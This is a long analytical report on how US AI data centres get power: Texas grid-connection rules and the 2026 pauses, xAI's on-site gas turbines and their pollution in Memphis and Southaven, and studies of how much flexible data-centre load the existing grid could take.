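A stricter rule covers data centres that connect directly to an existing power plant. Before a plant that ERCOT had registered by 1 September 2025 can supply a large load on its own site, ERCOT must study the arrangement and the Commission must approve it, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration*. A data centre beside an existing plant uses power that other customers were relying on, so the grid has less supply even if the data centre draws nothing from it. The rule does not apply to new plants, which don't take power from existing customers, and this is one reason for developers to build private power plants.

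The Freestone campus, about 80 miles south-east of Dallas, shows how the rule works. In February 2026 the data-centre company CyrusOne signed an agreement for 380 MW beside Constellation's Freestone Energy Center, a gas plant. A second phase would add another 380 MW, according to POWER's *Constellation, CyrusOne Announce Deal for Texas Data Center* (2026), and the full 760 MW would take much of the plant's output.

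The Commission approved the campus in May on condition that it can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT. Either response sends the plant's output back to the grid. Thirty minutes is quick enough for a shortage that ERCOT can forecast, such as on a hot evening when solar output falls, but too slow for the sudden failure of a large plant, which ERCOT has to cover with reserves that respond in seconds or minutes.

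If ERCOT invoked the condition for 40 hours a year, the campus would lose less than 0.5% of its running time, and none if its generators could carry the whole load. The benefit to the grid is harder to judge, because it depends on the gas plant running when ERCOT invokes the condition. During the winter storm of February 2021, when ERCOT ordered blackouts that lasted for days, many gas plants froze or ran out of fuel. The Commission has since set the same 30-minute limit for two more campuses, beside a wind farm in Armstrong County.

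### The pauses of 2026

On 10 June 2026, while the queue was still growing, Abbott told the Commission to make data centres pay in full for the grid equipment they need. In a letter to the Commission and ERCOT on 3 August, Abbott (2026) ordered an audit of every data centre in the connection process before any more could move forward. He argued that requests for five times the record peak could endanger the grid, and complained that some companies had not answered a state survey of their water and power use. Only 28 of 377 had replied by June.

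ERCOT responded the same day by pausing the group study. It also stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more switch on. Seventeen sites had finished every other step, and their combined demand was due to reach 6,608 MW over five years. Sites between 25 and 75 MW could still connect, but they also had to answer questions. On 20 August the Commission allowed ERCOT to sort projects provisionally during the audit, which led to the September totals.

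A second pause began on 21 September, when Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres until ERCOT finished the audit (National Law Review, 2026). The agency's automated system kept issuing construction permits for about a month, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition to Such Projects* (Hawking, 2026). The agency later suspended 17 of them.

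Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called his pause a sham. On 13 November his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information about the effects on local communities, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. The first permit seems to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. As of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections, so a company could get permission to build a data centre but not to connect it to the grid.

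ERCOT plans to file its findings by 10 December in two reports, one on which projects still qualify for the group study and one on the projects' effects on communities. The Commission is due to discuss them on 17 December. By 3 December, 95% of the projects had answered, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, so the public will mostly see totals.

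### Was the pause justified?

The best argument for an audit is that planners use these requests to decide which lines to build. A speculative project in PJM raises capacity prices within a year or two, but in Texas it can lead to a transmission line that other customers pay off over decades, because a developer's deposit usually covers only the upgrades for its own site. Utilities have proposed $33 billion of extra-high-voltage lines, partly to serve data centres. Days before Abbott's letter, two senior Republican politicians asked the Commission to reject the pending applications.

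The audit also had a 95% response rate, up from 7%. The two sets of questions differ, but the increase suggests that companies reply when their place in the queue depends on it.

That supports the threat of disqualification more than the pause. ERCOT had already planned to check developers' documents after sorting the projects and before publishing the study's results in April 2027. It could have removed any company that failed the check or refused to answer, without stopping the others. The letter forced it to do the checks first, which also delayed its long-term demand forecast and so the planning of new lines. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) noted in August that the April date had not changed, but ERCOT did not yet know whether it could meet it.

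The owners of the 17 finished sites have the strongest complaint. Each gigawatt of installed but idle equipment loses about $500 million of its useful life a month. The loss would be $3.3 billion a month if all 6.6 GW sat idle, but the real figure must be far lower, since the sites would have taken five years to reach full demand. Finished sites are also the least likely to be speculative. But these 17 would eventually use more power than all the large loads running in April, and regulators have much less leverage over a data centre once it is running. That is a good reason to check how the sites behave in a voltage dip before they start running, but in his letter Abbott asked mainly about ownership, tax breaks, water, power supply and noise.

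Other critics thought the pause too weak. Adrian Shelley, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called it "another Band-Aid" because Texas already has so many data centres running or on the way. The pause also barely changed the cost of making a speculative request. Higher deposits or a larger penalty for dropping out would shorten the queue more than a single audit, because developers can file new requests as soon as the audit ends.

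The reopening of connections may not last. Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, has promised her own moratorium until the legislature can pass new protections. The legislature meets from 12 January, and lawmakers have already filed several bills to restrict data centres.

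## On-site gas power, from Memphis onwards

A developer who cannot get a grid connection soon enough can build a power plant next to the data centre. The industry calls this on-site generation, or behind-the-meter power, because the plant is on the customer's side of the grid meter. Nearly all of these plants burn natural gas. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI, made the practice famous in Memphis, Tennessee.

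### Colossus 1 in Memphis

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build a supercomputer, Colossus, in the south of the city. The company brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how xAI did this without waiting for the grid. The company rented 16 MW gas turbines that fit on ordinary trucks, so it didn't have to wait for a factory to deliver them, and added 34 truck-mounted gas engines from the supplier VoltaGrid.

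The turbines had no air permit. xAI relied on an exemption that let it run them for 364 days, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group, counted as many as 35 turbines with a combined output of 421 MW, as De Chant reported in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* (2025). xAI paid $35 million for a substation so that the local utility could supply the site. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines with pollution controls. xAI removed the other 20, and the Greater Memphis Chamber described the remaining ones as emergency backup. The turbines had powered the site for about a year before the grid could take over.

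Burning gas at high temperature produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates asthma and other lung diseases. At TIME's request, University of Tennessee researchers compared satellite readings over South Memphis from before and after June 2024. Chow reported in *Inside Memphis' Battle Against Elon Musk's xAI Data Center* (2025) that average nitrogen dioxide levels rose by 3% and peak levels near the data centre rose by 79%. The average is more reliable, because a few days of still air can produce a high peak.

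### Colossus 2 and the state line

xAI's second Memphis data centre needed nearly 1 GW for its computers by July 2026. It stands a few hundred metres north of the Mississippi border. Its power plant stands on the other side, in Southaven, on land that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, present this as a way of choosing the regulator. Mississippi let xAI run turbines on trailers for up to 12 months without an air permit.

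The fleet grew from 27 turbines (495 MW) at the end of 2025 to 69 turbines (about 1.8 GW) in the summer of 2026. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines on the same site. Construction ran late, so the state let some of the temporary units stay five months longer, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

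The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. Under federal rules, a plant like this one needs a full review if it could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year at full capacity. The NAACP estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and called the data centre a matter of national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines do not count as "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but the company has lost its main argument for needing no permit.

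Two research groups have used satellites to study the pollution. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimate that after February 2026 the Southaven plant emitted about 870 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, roughly 19 times what they would expect from the permanent plant under its permit. They combined two weeks of hourly images at a time, rotated them to align the wind direction, and calculated how much gas the plume carried. They then corrected the result against seven power plants that measure their own emissions. In late July only 14 of the 69 turbines had selective catalytic reduction, which adds ammonia to the exhaust so that a catalyst can turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

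*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared each nitrogen dioxide reading with those from the same hour and day in the two previous years. Nitrogen dioxide around the turbines rose by about half between April and July, the most unusual increase at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. About 116,000 people live in the affected area, 76% of them Black. Two-thirds of the residents live in Tennessee, which had no say in the Mississippi authorisation.

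Using the turbine models and their running hours, Qiang and colleagues put emissions at 216 kg an hour, a quarter of Gauld and colleagues' estimate. They calculate that emissions at this rate cause about four premature deaths a year, over 80% of them outside Mississippi. The toll would be several times higher if Gauld and colleagues are right. Gas deliveries to the site imply emissions of 181–309 kg an hour in late summer, which favours the lower estimate.

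Temporary status also weakens the case for pollution controls. Qiang and colleagues estimate that catalytic reduction on a new turbine takes 9 to 10 years to prevent enough harm to cover its cost. A turbine may stay at one site for a year or two and then run elsewhere for decades. If each regulator considers only the stay at its own site, none would require controls, even if the turbine runs long enough in total to justify them.

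### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Utilities prefer large combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the waste heat to make steam for a second. These plants convert more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, but in some regions they take four to six years to go from planning to operation, so data-centre developers buy smaller machines. Pandey and colleagues gave these figures in December 2025, when costs and waiting times were both rising.

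| Plant | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks for truck-mounted units |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks for small units, up to 10 months for large ones |

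Rented or second-hand machines arrive sooner than new ones. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, also take only a few weeks to install and pollute the local air less. Bloom Energy is the main supplier.

Small machines need a lot of upkeep. The campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, has a permit for 620 engines. If all of them ran all year and each needed a service every 2,000 hours, technicians would carry out about 2,700 services a year, or seven a day.

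### Why lower uptime makes on-site plants affordable

The American grid supplies its customers 99.93% of the time on average. Data centres traditionally added batteries and diesel generators to reach 99.999%, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. An on-site plant can come close to that only with spare machines. Each spare adds 5% to the cost of the machines if a 1 GW site runs on twenty 50 MW turbines, but 50% if it runs on two 500 MW turbines, which is another reason to buy small units.

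AI companies now accept lower uptime. Many of Meta's own AI data centres have no backup generators and aim for 99%, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis. A training run can restart from its last saved copy, and companies have begun to tolerate more outages in inference too. Backup generators for a 1 GW site would cost about $1 billion and raise uptime only to about 99.9%, because human error and slow restarts cause most of the remaining failures.

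Whether to skip the generators depends on how much an hour of computing earns. In December 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that 1 GW earns $10–12 billion a year. At that rate the extra 79 hours are worth around $100 million a year, and the generators take ten years to pay for themselves. In September 2026 the firm wrote that 1 GW of inference can earn $100 billion a year, which would cut the payback time to little more than a year. Leaving out the generators therefore suits training better than a busy commercial service.

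Holbrook and colleagues report that an on-site plant for 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, even with lower uptime. That is double what Goldman Sachs assumes for 1 GW of ordinary generation, partly because the plant must also power the cooling and cover breakdowns. The Shackelford campus, for example, has permits for 2,582 MW of engines to supply 1.4 GW of computing equipment. But a finished 1 GW site that stands idle for ten months also loses $5 billion in equipment value, so a company that expects to wait longer than that for the grid can justify the plant by the avoided loss alone.

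### SemiAnalysis's forecast and its rivals

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. They track 40,000 existing and planned generators and use past construction times and satellite images to forecast when new ones will start running. They estimate each plant's accredited capacity with their own model and calculate the headroom in each region.

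By this method the country adds only about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. Developers will complete less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027. They will add more than 20 GW a year each of solar and batteries, but new solar farms produce power at the same hours as existing ones and do little for the evening peak. SemiAnalysis expects annual data-centre additions to grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. Other customers need some of the new capacity too, and headroom turns negative by 2027.

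The supply side of the argument fits the shortfalls in PJM's auctions, but the demand side is much less certain. The additions SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2026 and 2030 total 105 GW, excluding the three years between. The energy research firm BloombergNEF expects all American data centres, old and new, to reach 118 GW in 2030, according to *Clean Energy Is Poised to Set New Records in the US* (Kaufman, Wade and colleagues, 2026). If BloombergNEF's forecast is closer to the truth, 15–20 GW a year of new grid capacity would meet much more of the added demand.

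A grid with negative headroom can still accept data centres, as PJM does. The forecast leaves out data centres that reduce their load at peak times, although it acknowledges that this could free tens of gigawatts.

SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to the models behind these numbers and advertises them throughout the article. It also sells research on which equipment makers will profit from on-site power. It therefore gains from interest in the trend, though its clients would notice if the forecasts were badly wrong. The models are private, so outsiders can't easily check the capacity SemiAnalysis assigns to each plant.

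Goldman Sachs gave a lower estimate in November 2025, expecting on-site plants to meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data-centre demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). Counts of actual projects vary even more, because they include projects at different stages of development. The market-research firm Cleanview tracks individual plants through permits and satellite images. Its latest totals are in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), and BloombergNEF's are in EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

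| Count | Date | Capacity | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview | October 2026 | 4.9 GW | Plants in operation |
| Cleanview | October 2026 | 15.8 GW | Plants under construction |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2026 | 75 GW | Binding orders for equipment |
| Cleanview | October 2026 | Over 115 GW | Announced plans |
| BloombergNEF | November 2026 | 165 GW | Announced plans |

The title of SemiAnalysis's article suggests that on-site power could exceed 40 GW by 2028. Plants now running or under construction total about 21 GW, so developers would have to start and finish roughly as much again in two years. The orders make that possible, but delays could lower the total. Cleanview's earlier forecast, in Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, ranges from 5 to 13 GW for the end of 2027, depending on how many projects with tenants finish on time. The low end now looks too low because construction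 has sped up since then.

### Who is building

Nearly every large AI company has ordered on-site power. Microsoft signed up for over 5 GW in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including 2.7 GW from the oil company Chevron in West Texas. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reports that Amazon is behind a 7.5 GW plant in the same region. Google, long the most reluctant, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County, Texas, and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. Anthropic's main Texas campus will have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. Meta designed a campus in Ohio never to connect to the PJM grid.

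Smaller orders continue too. *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor, 2026) reported a deal by ERock, a Houston supplier of gas generators, on 3 December. Texas has now permitted about 26 GW of on-site gas plants for data centres, including the Shackelford plant, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

### Pipelines, queues, gas prices and neighbours

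A gas plant also needs a pipeline. New Mexico blocked the pipeline planned for a 2.45 GW plant at Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, and Thomas expects the site to miss its 2027 opening. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant. Seven of the nine stages of its $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft depend on that plant. Both projects have since turned to fuel cells.

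Equipment is also scarce. Waits for some large turbines exceed five years, and the transformers that connect a plant to its site now take three to four years, up from a norm of about 18 months. More suppliers have entered the market in response. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres in 2025 and 22 a year later. Turbines from failed projects are also starting to come up for resale.

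Projects fail partly because lenders want a signed tenant before they finance a plant, while tenants want a firm completion date before they sign. Fermi America, which promised to build the world's largest private grid at a site in Texas, had no tenant by June 2026. Satellite images showed no noticeable construction at the site for months, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

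Gas may also become more expensive. BloombergNEF expects American gas production to fall short of demand as soon as 2028. A simple turbine burns roughly 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per MWh, so a price rise of $1 per million Btu adds about $10 per MWh, or 1% of the cost of computing. AI companies could easily absorb that, but it would be much harder on households that heat with gas and customers of grids that depend on it.

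The announced plants would emit 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if developers built them all, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). The American power industry emitted about 1,485 million tonnes in 2025. BloombergNEF puts the increase at only 10% of that total, presumably because the grid would have emitted much of the rest while supplying the same data centres. Many owners describe their plant as a bridge to a grid connection, as the one at Colossus 1 was, but once they have paid for it, they may find it cheaper to keep running it.

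People who live near on-site gas plants can judge their effects without waiting for national totals. In Virginia, Vantage has run a data centre on eight turbines since September 2025 because the utility could not connect it for years. Some residents a few hundred feet away compare the noise to jet engines. In Texas, opponents of Chevron's plant for Microsoft have asked for a formal hearing, and the state's environmental commissioners vote on those requests on 16 December. Governor-elect Hinojosa has said she has no power to stop data centres that already hold permits.

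## The estimate that 76 gigawatts of new load could fit on the existing US grid

Developers build private gas plants largely because the grid cannot guarantee them power during the few hours when it is most strained. A data centre that agreed to draw less in those hours could use the capacity the grid has to spare in most others, and might connect years sooner. In February 2025 researchers at Duke University estimated that the existing American grid could take 76 GW of new load, about a tenth of the country's peak demand, if that load gave up 0.25% of its yearly energy. Technology companies now campaign on a larger, round figure of 100 GW.

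### How the Duke researchers reached 76 GW

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) collected hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which together serve 95% of the country's peak load. Demand in these areas averaged 53% of its peak. For each area, the researchers treated the highest summer and highest winter demand in those nine years as the limit on what the grid can serve, because planners had prepared it to meet those peaks.

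They then added a new load that draws a constant L gigawatts all year, except when total demand would pass the limit:

cut in an hour = max(0, D + L − P)

Here D is existing demand in that hour and P is the peak limit for the season. They added up the hourly cuts for each year and averaged the totals over the nine years. An area's headroom is the largest L for which

average yearly cut ≤ c × L × 8,760 hours

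where c is the share of its maximum yearly energy that the new load agrees to give up.

Suppose a grid has a limit of 100 GW and a new 10 GW load connects. While existing demand stays below 90 GW, the new load runs in full. When existing demand reaches 96 GW, the new load must cut its use by 6 GW, and at 100 GW it must stop. If existing demand passes 90 GW in 60 hours of the year and the cuts in those hours average 3.65 GW, they total 219 GWh. That is 0.25% of the 87,600 GWh the load could use in a year, so this grid has 10 GW of headroom at 0.25% curtailment. A larger load would have to cut more deeply and more often.

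The table gives the national totals, with hours averaged across the 22 areas.

| Energy given up | New load | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut of more than half | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 43 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 204 | 4.5 hours |

Grids with sharp, rare peaks have the most room for new load for their size, because the new load has to reduce its use during only a few hours. California's demand is steadier in its busiest season, so it can take less new load relative to its peak.

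In the most popular regions, developers want to build more than the estimated headroom could supply. At 1% curtailment, the Duke study estimates headroom of 23.6 GW in PJM and 14.7 GW in ERCOT, while data-centre load is expected to grow by about 30 GW in PJM by 2030 and perhaps 33 GW in Texas by 2032. Norris and colleagues warn against concluding that the country can meet its demand without new power plants and lines.

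The method may be too cautious because it doesn't count the reserve that planners hold above the record peak as headroom. That argument has weakened in PJM, which expects to miss its reserve target in 2028/29. In other respects the method is generous. It leaves out transmission lines and the time that power plants need to start up or change their output. It also uses peak demand to find the hours of greatest strain, although on grids with a lot of solar power the greatest strain may come later, after sunset. The researchers call the result a first-order estimate.

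### What a small share of energy can hide

For a steady 1 GW load, 0.25% of a year's energy is 21.9 GWh. Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, point out that this could mean a single 22-hour shutdown or 175 hours of 12.5% cuts. To handle the shutdown, the operator needs either 1 GW of backup power or a site that can stop completely for most of a day. The shallower cuts require only 125 MW, which the operator could perhaps find by slowing some of the chips.

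The popular version of the Duke result is close to the shallow case. According to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*, data centres that cut their use by 25% for two hours at a time, for less than 200 hours a year, could unlock 100 GW. These numbers are roughly the averages for the 0.5% case. Giving up 0.5% of the year's energy is equivalent to shutting down completely for 43.8 hours, and spreading that over 177 hours gives an average cut of about 25%. But 71 of the 177 hours in the Duke data need a cut of more than 25%, and a site that could never cut more than that would leave the grid short in those hours.

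The Duke formula also implies that the new load must sometimes come off the grid completely. In the hour that set an area's record, existing demand D equals the limit P, so the cut equals the whole new load L. This happens at least once in the nine years in every area. In a year when demand stays below the record, the deepest cut is smaller.

### The EPRI test

Johnson and Blanford of EPRI and Bistline of Watershed and MIT tested the Duke result with US-REGEN. This model divides the country into 16 regions and finds the cheapest way, hour by hour, to run power plants, batteries and the lines between regions. They kept the generating fleet as it was in 2024, about 1,240 GW, and added between 10 and 150 GW of constant new load. Cutting the new load cost $100,000 per MWh in the model, so it happened only when nothing else could balance the grid. The model could place the new load wherever that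 kept the cuts smallest.

The two methods agree closely on how much energy new load must give up. In the EPRI test, 75, 100 and 125 GW of new load have to give up 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.9% of their yearly energy. The Duke study found 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% for almost the same amounts of load. The table gives the figures behind those shares. Except in the third row, they are averages across regions, weighted by how much new load each region takes.

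| New load | 25 GW | 50 GW | 75 GW | 100 GW | 150 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of yearly energy cut | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Deepest cut | 53% | 79% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| Regions with a cut above 90% in some hour | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Hours with any cut | 2 | 16 | 62 | 146 | 459 |
| Hours with a cut above 50% | Under 1 | 4 | 11 | 26 | 82 |
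| Hours with a cut above 90% | Under 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Separate events | 1 | 7 | 17 | 33 | 72 |
| Longest event | 2 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours | 13 hours | 26 hours |

The first 10 GW of new load needs no cuts. The model puts 90% of it in California, Texas and the southern mountain states, where batteries can shift their output into the hour of greatest strain. As more load is added, the batteries soon run out of stored energy, and by 50 GW the new load in 14 of the 16 regions has to drop by more than 90% in at least one hour. Operators have shown only much smaller cuts on a working AI cluster, and the published one that Johnson and colleagues cite was 25% for three hours.

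Johnson and colleagues write that earlier estimates report only the energy cut, which is a little unfair to the Duke study. It also reported how many hours a year have cuts of a given depth, and the two studies agree on this too. At about 100 GW, both find cuts of more than half in 20 to 30 hours a year. The Duke study did not report the deepest cut in any single hour, which determines how much backup a site needs.

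Deep cuts in power use need not be expensive if the work can stop. With 50 GW of new load, each gigawatt would lose the equivalent of less than nine hours of full operation a year. The lost equipment time would be worth under $6 million, about a thousandth of the cost of leaving the equipment idle for a year. A company that sells a service around the clock would want backup generators instead, even if it has recently done without them. The generators cost as much as two months of idle equipment, so a developer facing a long wait for a grid connection could still save money by buying them.

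The choice of backup depends on how long the events last. At 50 GW of new load, no event in any region lasts longer than eight hours, so a large battery could cover them all. At 100 GW, the longest event averages 13 hours across regions and reaches 43 in the worst one, where operators would probably need generators or have to shut down.

### Where the headroom is, and where developers are building

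The sites in the EPRI test come from the model, but developers also want fibre, water, land and workers. Johnson and colleagues compared the model's sites with EPRI's forecast of 49 GW of new data-centre load between 2024 and 2030, which is based on announced projects. About 40% of that load is in Texas and the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. The forecast puts about 13 GW in the South Atlantic, compared with less than 4 GW in the model.

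If developers built 49 GW of data centres where they have announced them, and nobody added power plants, those in the South Atlantic would have to cut their load in more than 550 hours a year, over 88 events, and would lose about 2% of their energy. Six regions, including Texas and the Ohio Valley, could not keep the loss under 0.1%. If the same 49 GW were placed where the model shows spare capacity, every region could keep the loss below that level.

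A 2% loss would cost a 1 GW site about $120 million a year in lost equipment time, which many developers would accept to avoid a year's wait. The region would face a harder problem. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the South Atlantic could not serve the announced load from its own plants and would need to import about 29 TWh more a year, over lines that the model represents only roughly.

They conclude that 100 GW is about twice what their idealised cases support within practical limits, and that the gap widens at the announced sites. The factor of two is partly a judgement about how many hours of cuts are practical. In most regions the deepest cuts are already nearly total at 50 GW, so the main change between 50 and 100 GW is that the number of hours with cuts rises from 16 to 146.

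They also call their results upper bounds, which is mostly right, because the model leaves out local lines, plant breakdowns, extreme weather in other years and growth in other customers' demand. But they assume that every region had exactly the reserve it needed in 2024, which understates the room in regions that had more. Both studies describe the grid as it stood in 2024 or earlier, and data centres that connected on firm terms have presumably taken some of that room already.

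### Emissions and prices

Data centres that fit under the existing peak still use energy all year, and existing plants have to produce it. Johnson and colleagues ran a second set of cases in which companies could build new plants for the same new load. In both sets, generating power for the new load emits more carbon dioxide per MWh than the existing grid. But emissions from serving the new load are up to 24% lower when companies can build, because old coal plants run less. These figures leave out emissions from the data centres' backup generators.

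Without new plants, the wholesale price of energy is 4% higher at 75 GW of new load, and 28% higher at 150 GW, than it would be if new plants were built. The difference is only beginning to appear at 50 GW. This price excludes capacity payments, which have caused most of the recent trouble in PJM and which flexible data centres could help to hold down. Relying on existing plants still lowers total power system costs throughout the range Johnson and colleagues tested, because it saves more on construction than it adds in fuel. They did not count what data centres would spend on backup or lose by stopping, so the comparison omits the main cost of flexibility.

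Evolved Energy Research's *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs* suggests how that cost would grow. In the firm's model of California's grid, the first flexible data centres stay under the existing peak cheaply by running emergency diesel generators for a small number of hours. As more connect, they need backup for more hours and have to buy more expensive equipment. The cost rises sharply if regulators allow only batteries, which sit idle for most of the year.

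### Adding the transmission lines

Johnson and colleagues say the largest source of error in their estimate is probably that it leaves out transmission limits. A data centre can overload a line near its site even when regional demand stays within its peak. They cite an EPRI study in which transmission bottlenecks substantially reduced headroom. That study used a simplified model of the Texas grid in 2030, according to EPRI's *Thought Leadership* page.

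In *To Defer or To Shift?*, Chen and Zheng (2026) of the University of Alberta included power lines in two standard test networks, one with 14 connection points and one with 240 that represents the western grid. Their data centres can delay work or move it to another site, but must complete all of it. Flexibility cut costs by 3–21%, depending on where the data centres were and how congested the lines were. Moving work between sites helped most when lines were full, while delaying it by more than three hours added little benefit. In some cases flexibility increased the generating capacity built in the model, because data centres that could move their load made better use of cheap plants, which made more of those plants worth building. The test networks are too simple to give a national figure, but the results show that the Duke method's central assumption, that a cut in load replaces a new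 plant, does not always hold.

In *Flexible Data Centers*, Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues (2025) used a real utility's network to examine six possible data-centre sites in PJM. Four lacked enough transmission capacity for a new data centre, and all six faced PJM's shortage of generation. The researchers work at the software companies Camus and encoord and at Princeton University, and Google paid for the research and reviewed it before publication.

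Their proposal has a separate remedy for each problem. For the lines, the data centre accepts a flexible connection, which is firm for part of its load and non-firm for the rest. When the lines are full, it uses batteries, generators or slower computing. For generation, the data centre brings its own capacity, much as in PJM's later plan. It can contract for this capacity with new power plants, storage or customers who agree to cut their use.

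At the sites with limited transmission, transmission limits caused cuts in only 7 to 35 hours a year, though single events lasted 4 to 16 hours. Generation shortages added about 32 hours, mostly in extreme weather. Full grid power was available for more than 99% of the year. The total hours of cuts are lower than in the Duke study's 0.25% case, partly because the data centre has bought capacity for the firm part of its load.

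The proposal's main claimed benefit is that a 500 MW data centre could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than usual. This gain follows from the researchers' assumptions that a data centre and its standard connection take two years to build, major transmission upgrades take five to seven, and new generation takes about five to get through the grid-connection queue. The plan therefore depends on finding generation projects that are already well advanced, or on building generation at the site with scarce equipment.

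They estimate that each gigawatt of firm data-centre demand adds $764 million to the cost of supplying power, apparently per year. Making 20% of the load flexible avoids $78 million of this, about a tenth. The data centre covers another $326 million by bringing its own capacity and $329 million through its ordinary energy bill. Most of the protection for other customers therefore comes from making the data centre pay for its supply, which a regulator could also require of an inflexible site.

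PJM's pending plan for non-firm service matches the first half of this proposal. The region has no standard way to carry out the second half, bringing new capacity, because FERC rejected PJM's rules for it.

### Duke's estimate of the savings

In February 2026 Duke researchers Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing studied how flexible data centres would affect investment over the next decade. Unlike the 2025 study, theirs allows companies to build new plants and includes fuel and construction costs. In most of their scenarios, flexibility saves the power system $40–150 billion over ten years, according to *Key Takeaways* (2026) from Duke's Nicholas Institute, which published both studies.

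In the mildest scenario, data centres disconnect completely in the costliest 1% or 2% of peak hours, which reduces construction of new gas plants by up to 15%, or roughly 12 GW, Latitude Media reports. If 20% of the data centres' demand is flexible all year, the reduction is nearly 20%, and if 50% is flexible, the reduction is nearly 50%. Even the mildest scenario assumes the total shutdowns that the EPRI test found to be necessary, and the model does not account for whether cloud customers would tolerate them.

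Data centres' power would cost $2.50–8.00 less per MWh, and retail prices would fall by 0.5–2.8%. For an AI company, even a saving of $8.00 per MWh is under 1% of the cost of computing, so the main incentive has to be an earlier grid connection.

Ross and Ewing expect emissions to fall in the long run, because flexible demand leads companies to build fewer gas plants and more renewables. They accept that emissions may rise at first as old plants run more. An early rise would fit the EPRI test, which shows what happens before the fleet of power plants has had time to change. The Nicholas Institute describes the findings as illustrative, and on the report's page it gives the savings only as "tens of billions of dollars".

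### The case for 100 GW

The campaign for flexible connections took shape in September 2026, when Google, NVIDIA and the start-up Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance. Its members include Anthropic and several power companies. Emerald AI sells software that adjusts a data centre's power use. Its chief executive, Varun Sivaram, argues for 100 GW in a Fortune article. In *Data centers can be good citizens*, Sivaram (2026) says that moderate flexibility in the grid's worst hours would be enough.

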